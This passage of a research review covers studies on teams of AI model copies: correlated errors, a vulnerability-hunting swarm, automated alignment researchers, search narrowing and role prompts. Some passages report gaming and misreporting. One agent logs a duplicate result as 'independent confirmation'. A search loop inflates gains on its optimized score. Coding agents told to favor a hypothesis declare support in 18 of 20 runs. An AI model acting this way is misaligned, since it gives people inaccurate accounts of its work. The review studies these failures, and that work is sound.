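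If the agents' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, a group of any size is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent agents, or about 1.1 when the correlation is 0.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that mixing different models helps only partly, because their errors are correlated too.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates two causes of shared error. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the error in the evidence that all the agents read, and $\nu^2$ the variance of each agent's error in reading it. If the reading errors of any two agents have correlation $\gamma$, the variance of the group's average can never fall below

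$$\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2$$

With $\sigma^2 = \nu^2 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a single agent has a variance of 2, and even with a million agents the variance stays above 1.5. Different memories might lower $\gamma$ if they make the copies misread things differently. To reduce $\sigma^2$, the copies need different evidence.

### A swarm looking for security flaws

Anthropic's vulnerability search is the largest test of joint search among these studies. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a shared forum, separate virtual machines and 15 open-source projects to examine. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The 45 agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular ways of finding vulnerabilities.

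Using Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Independent agents, each assigned to a section of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Inside those directories, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

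Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists. But the independent agents' list was short, and the swarm found more than half of the vulnerabilities on it.

The result supports diversity of search, since agents that could choose where to look searched more widely. It doesn't show that specialization caused the gain, because the swarm also had a larger budget, a forum and freedom to leave the core directories. Anthropic did not run a similar swarm whose members could not specialize, and it does not report how much individual members' findings overlapped.

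The search provides little evidence about whether the agents' errors are independent, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. The peer reviews would be a better place to look for shared mistakes, but Anthropic does not report how often reviewers caught a false finding.

Working together is harder when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged a much smaller share of their proposed code changes as the swarm grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

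### Giving copies different starting points

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives more direct evidence that differences between copies can help. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher. Their score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed. Each copy got a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The copies ran their own experiments and shared findings and code.

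After 800 hours of combined work, the copies reached a score of 0.97, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. When Anthropic left out the different starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. A small difference in context made the team considerably better at searching. But the copies made much less progress when they had to follow a prescribed workflow.

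People wrote these differences in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that copies would develop useful ones on their own. The team also had a single score to improve, and its best method produced no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel, each with its own memory file, and shared a forum and a leaderboard. Runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did not produce better results. Each of these runs used just one human idea, so they tested whether that idea was better than what the agents would choose themselves. The earlier project gave every copy a different direction, so the two results do not conflict.

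Copies can duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared their notes and attempts while working on libexpat, a program for reading XML files. Two of them independently chose the same next step and submitted it within about two minutes of each other, with the same score. One then recorded its result as an independent confirmation of the other's. It later posted a note claiming this line of work, but the two overlapped again because the other agent would have seen the claim only by rereading the right note. In Anthropic's conformity tests, copies that could communicate also crowded into the same projects.

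### When experience narrows the search

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that research agents become more conservative as their sessions grow, so they stop improving whether an operator runs one for longer or several in parallel. Teams that combined communication with deliberate forgetting did 10 percent better on average than strong teams of parallel agents. Separate histories could therefore make copies differ from one another while each copy explores less.

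*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this narrowing in single research agents. Each agent repeatedly changed the code for training or prompting a small model, tested the result and kept the changes that improved a score. The researchers ran this loop for up to 500 rounds on each of four tasks. They measured variety in four ways, including comparing the text of the code changes and grouping one-sentence descriptions of each change's purpose.

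The text stayed about equally varied, but the number of groups fell by 50 to 70 percent. The agent kept editing different lines to make the same few kinds of change. Someone comparing two copies by their code could mistake different wording for different ideas.

The narrower search also produced less reliable improvements. After 300 rounds, gains on the score the agent was optimizing were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 hardly helped. He and colleagues then changed the loop in three ways:

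- It favored kinds of change that the agent had recently neglected.
- It rejected proposals too similar to any of the last 200 accepted ones.
- It occasionally checked progress on a separate test, and went back to an earlier version if the gains were not carrying over.

With all three changes, the number of groups fell by 21 percent instead of 68 percent. On tests that no part of the loop used, the share of the gain that held up rose from 41 to 74 percent. The first two changes alone raised it to 67 percent.

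Memory can also widen an agent's search, if the harness uses it as a list of things not to repeat. A team could share such a list, so that each copy avoids what the others have tried. He and colleagues did not test teams, and their results come from only three to five runs per task. The results concern how varied the search is and don't show whether two copies would narrow to the same ideas, though the agent's initial preference for changing optimizer settings suggests that copies would at least start by trying the same kind of change.

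### Different methods, similar findings

Copies can vary their methods a great deal even without separate memories. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex each made 20 attempts to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with no memory carried between attempts. The researchers compared these attempts with those of human teams that had analyzed the same data in an earlier study.

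An attempt usually included many statistical models, which differed in the countries, survey questions and calculations they used. The researchers listed 174 possible choices. For each pair of statistical models, they took the choices used in at least one and calculated the share used in both.

| | Statistical models | Median similarity of two models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | about 0.45 |
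| 20 Claude Code runs | 1,058 | about 0.45 |
| 20 Codex runs | 359 | 0.70 |

By this measure, the methods of the Claude Code runs varied as much as those of the human teams. But the measure can exaggerate the differences between runs. If every run tries the same long list of options, two statistical models from different runs will usually differ even though the runs as a whole are alike. The Claude Code runs did overlap in this way. All 20 analyzed attitudes to jobs, income differences and housing, and 90 percent planned to repeat the analysis with one country left out at a time.

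The findings varied much less. Each agent's average estimate was close to zero, and only 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The estimates mostly resembled those of the human teams, which is some reassurance that the agents weren't all making the same error. But on a scale combining several survey questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction, perhaps because the agents built the scale more uniformly.

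In a further test, varied methods gave little protection against a shared mistake. The researchers told new runs to select whichever results best fitted the hypothesis. With Claude Code, the share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose only from 19 to 26 percent, but the number of runs that declared it supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. With Codex, the number of runs declaring support rose from 3 to 5. The Claude Code runs still used many methods, yet nearly all drew the conclusion that the instruction favored. The experiment is therefore evidence that runs search in different ways, but not that their errors are independent. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only one research question, and the runs had no histories that could have made some of them more resistant.

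### Whether different contexts separate the mistakes

Separate histories probably wouldn't make the copies' errors independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each tried to understand the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. All three were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of this came from some teammates being harder to understand than others. That difficulty and the models' accuracy alone predict 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as independence would. Seeing the same transcript explained only part of the pattern.

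Giving copies different instructions can make their errors somewhat less correlated. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model played an advocate, a domain expert and a skeptic who together judged whether evidence supported a claim. The correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors was 0.86 across all the datasets. The correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors was 0.52, and it fell to 0.29 and 0.38 on two harder datasets.

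This gives some support to independence of error, and it suggests that notes that make one copy more skeptical could help a team. But a lower correlation isn't valuable in itself, since an agent that guesses at random also makes independent errors. The team must also be able to use the disagreement. Here a majority vote came before the skeptic's veto, so the advocate and the expert could settle the result together even when the skeptic had something to add.

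### Roles without better first answers

Dividing a task among copies might help if each becomes better at its part. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Division of Labor* with teams of three copies of a model solving competition mathematics problems. In one team, a planner prepared the approach, an executor carried it out and a reviewer checked the answer. In the other, all three copies received the same general prompt. Both teams were allowed the same number of model calls.

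The role prompts made the copies specialize. Without roles, all three copies gave their own final answer in at least 85 percent of first rounds, compared with at most 12 percent with roles. But roles did not make the team's first submitted answer more accurate. Accuracy was the same either way for Gemma 4, about the same for Llama 3.3, and 5 percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss.

The teams differed more after a wrong first answer. They could submit further attempts to an evaluator that knew the correct solution and returned a verdict and a hint. With Gemma 4, the team without roles eventually corrected 61 percent of its wrong first answers, compared with 22 percent for the team with roles. The reviewer often refused to submit an answer, so its team got less feedback. On a smaller set of problems, keeping the roles but submitting an answer every round raised the share corrected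 from 20 to 61 percent.

The copies were poor at correcting one another without outside help. When the researchers withheld the evaluator's feedback from the Gemma team without roles, the team corrected only 5 percent of its wrong answers and usually repeated the same wrong answer. This is evidence that copies don't make errors independently, at least when they read the same discussion. The roles came from prompts, not months of separate work, so the study can't rule out that experienced specialists would do better. The comparisons of how well teams recovered from wrong answers were also exploratory.

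### Remembering whom to ask

Copies that have different information could benefit from remembering which of their peers are worth consulting. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain in Answer Accuracy*. Six copies of one model answered questions, each with a single passage to read. Two copies always received useful passages and the other four irrelevant ones, but nobody told them which copies had the useful passages. After giving a first answer, each copy read one peer's previous answer and revised its own in each of three rounds.

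A separate program chose whom each agent would consult. It kept a record for every pair of agents and updated it after each revision, using the correct answer as feedback. After 40 questions, the researchers tested the agents on 40 new ones under four conditions. In three, the program started with its saved records, no records, or records shuffled among colleagues so that none kept their own. In the fourth, the agents chose at random. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the correct wording, with 100 as a perfect match.

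| Records at the start | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 14.9 |
| Saved | 33.6 | 15.1 |
| Shuffled | 33.6 | 14.4 |
| Random choice throughout | 31.6 | 13.8 |

Saved records led agents to consult another agent with useful evidence more often than agents starting without records did, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen and 4.1 for Gemma. Their answers did not clearly improve, though a small gain is still possible. The estimated effect on the score was between −3.2 and +0.6 points for Qwen and between −0.6 and +1.0 for Gemma.

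Shuffling the records was meant to test whether it matters that a memory belongs to the right colleague. For Qwen, the saved records led to better choices than the shuffled ones, but the scores were practically identical. The shuffle was only a partial test, because about a third of the records on agents with useful evidence were still attached to an agent with useful evidence afterward. The program also kept learning during the second set of questions, so it could correct a bad start.

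One reason for the lack of improvement may be that agents often didn't accept what they read. When a Qwen agent read an answer that differed from its own, it adopted that answer only about a quarter of the time. The agents exchanged only short answers, so they couldn't see the evidence behind them. In this study, then, the copies' memories changed how they worked together, with no detected benefit for accuracy. Memory might even do harm when useful information moves to different agents. After the researchers moved the useful passages in a further test with a smaller Qwen model, agents with saved records scored 1.5 points lower than agents without them, but the researchers' preplanned comparison was inconclusive.

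Copies can also fail to use what only one of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. With most of these models, an operator whose copies have learned different things would do better to give all their notes to one agent and let it decide alone, if the notes fit in its context.
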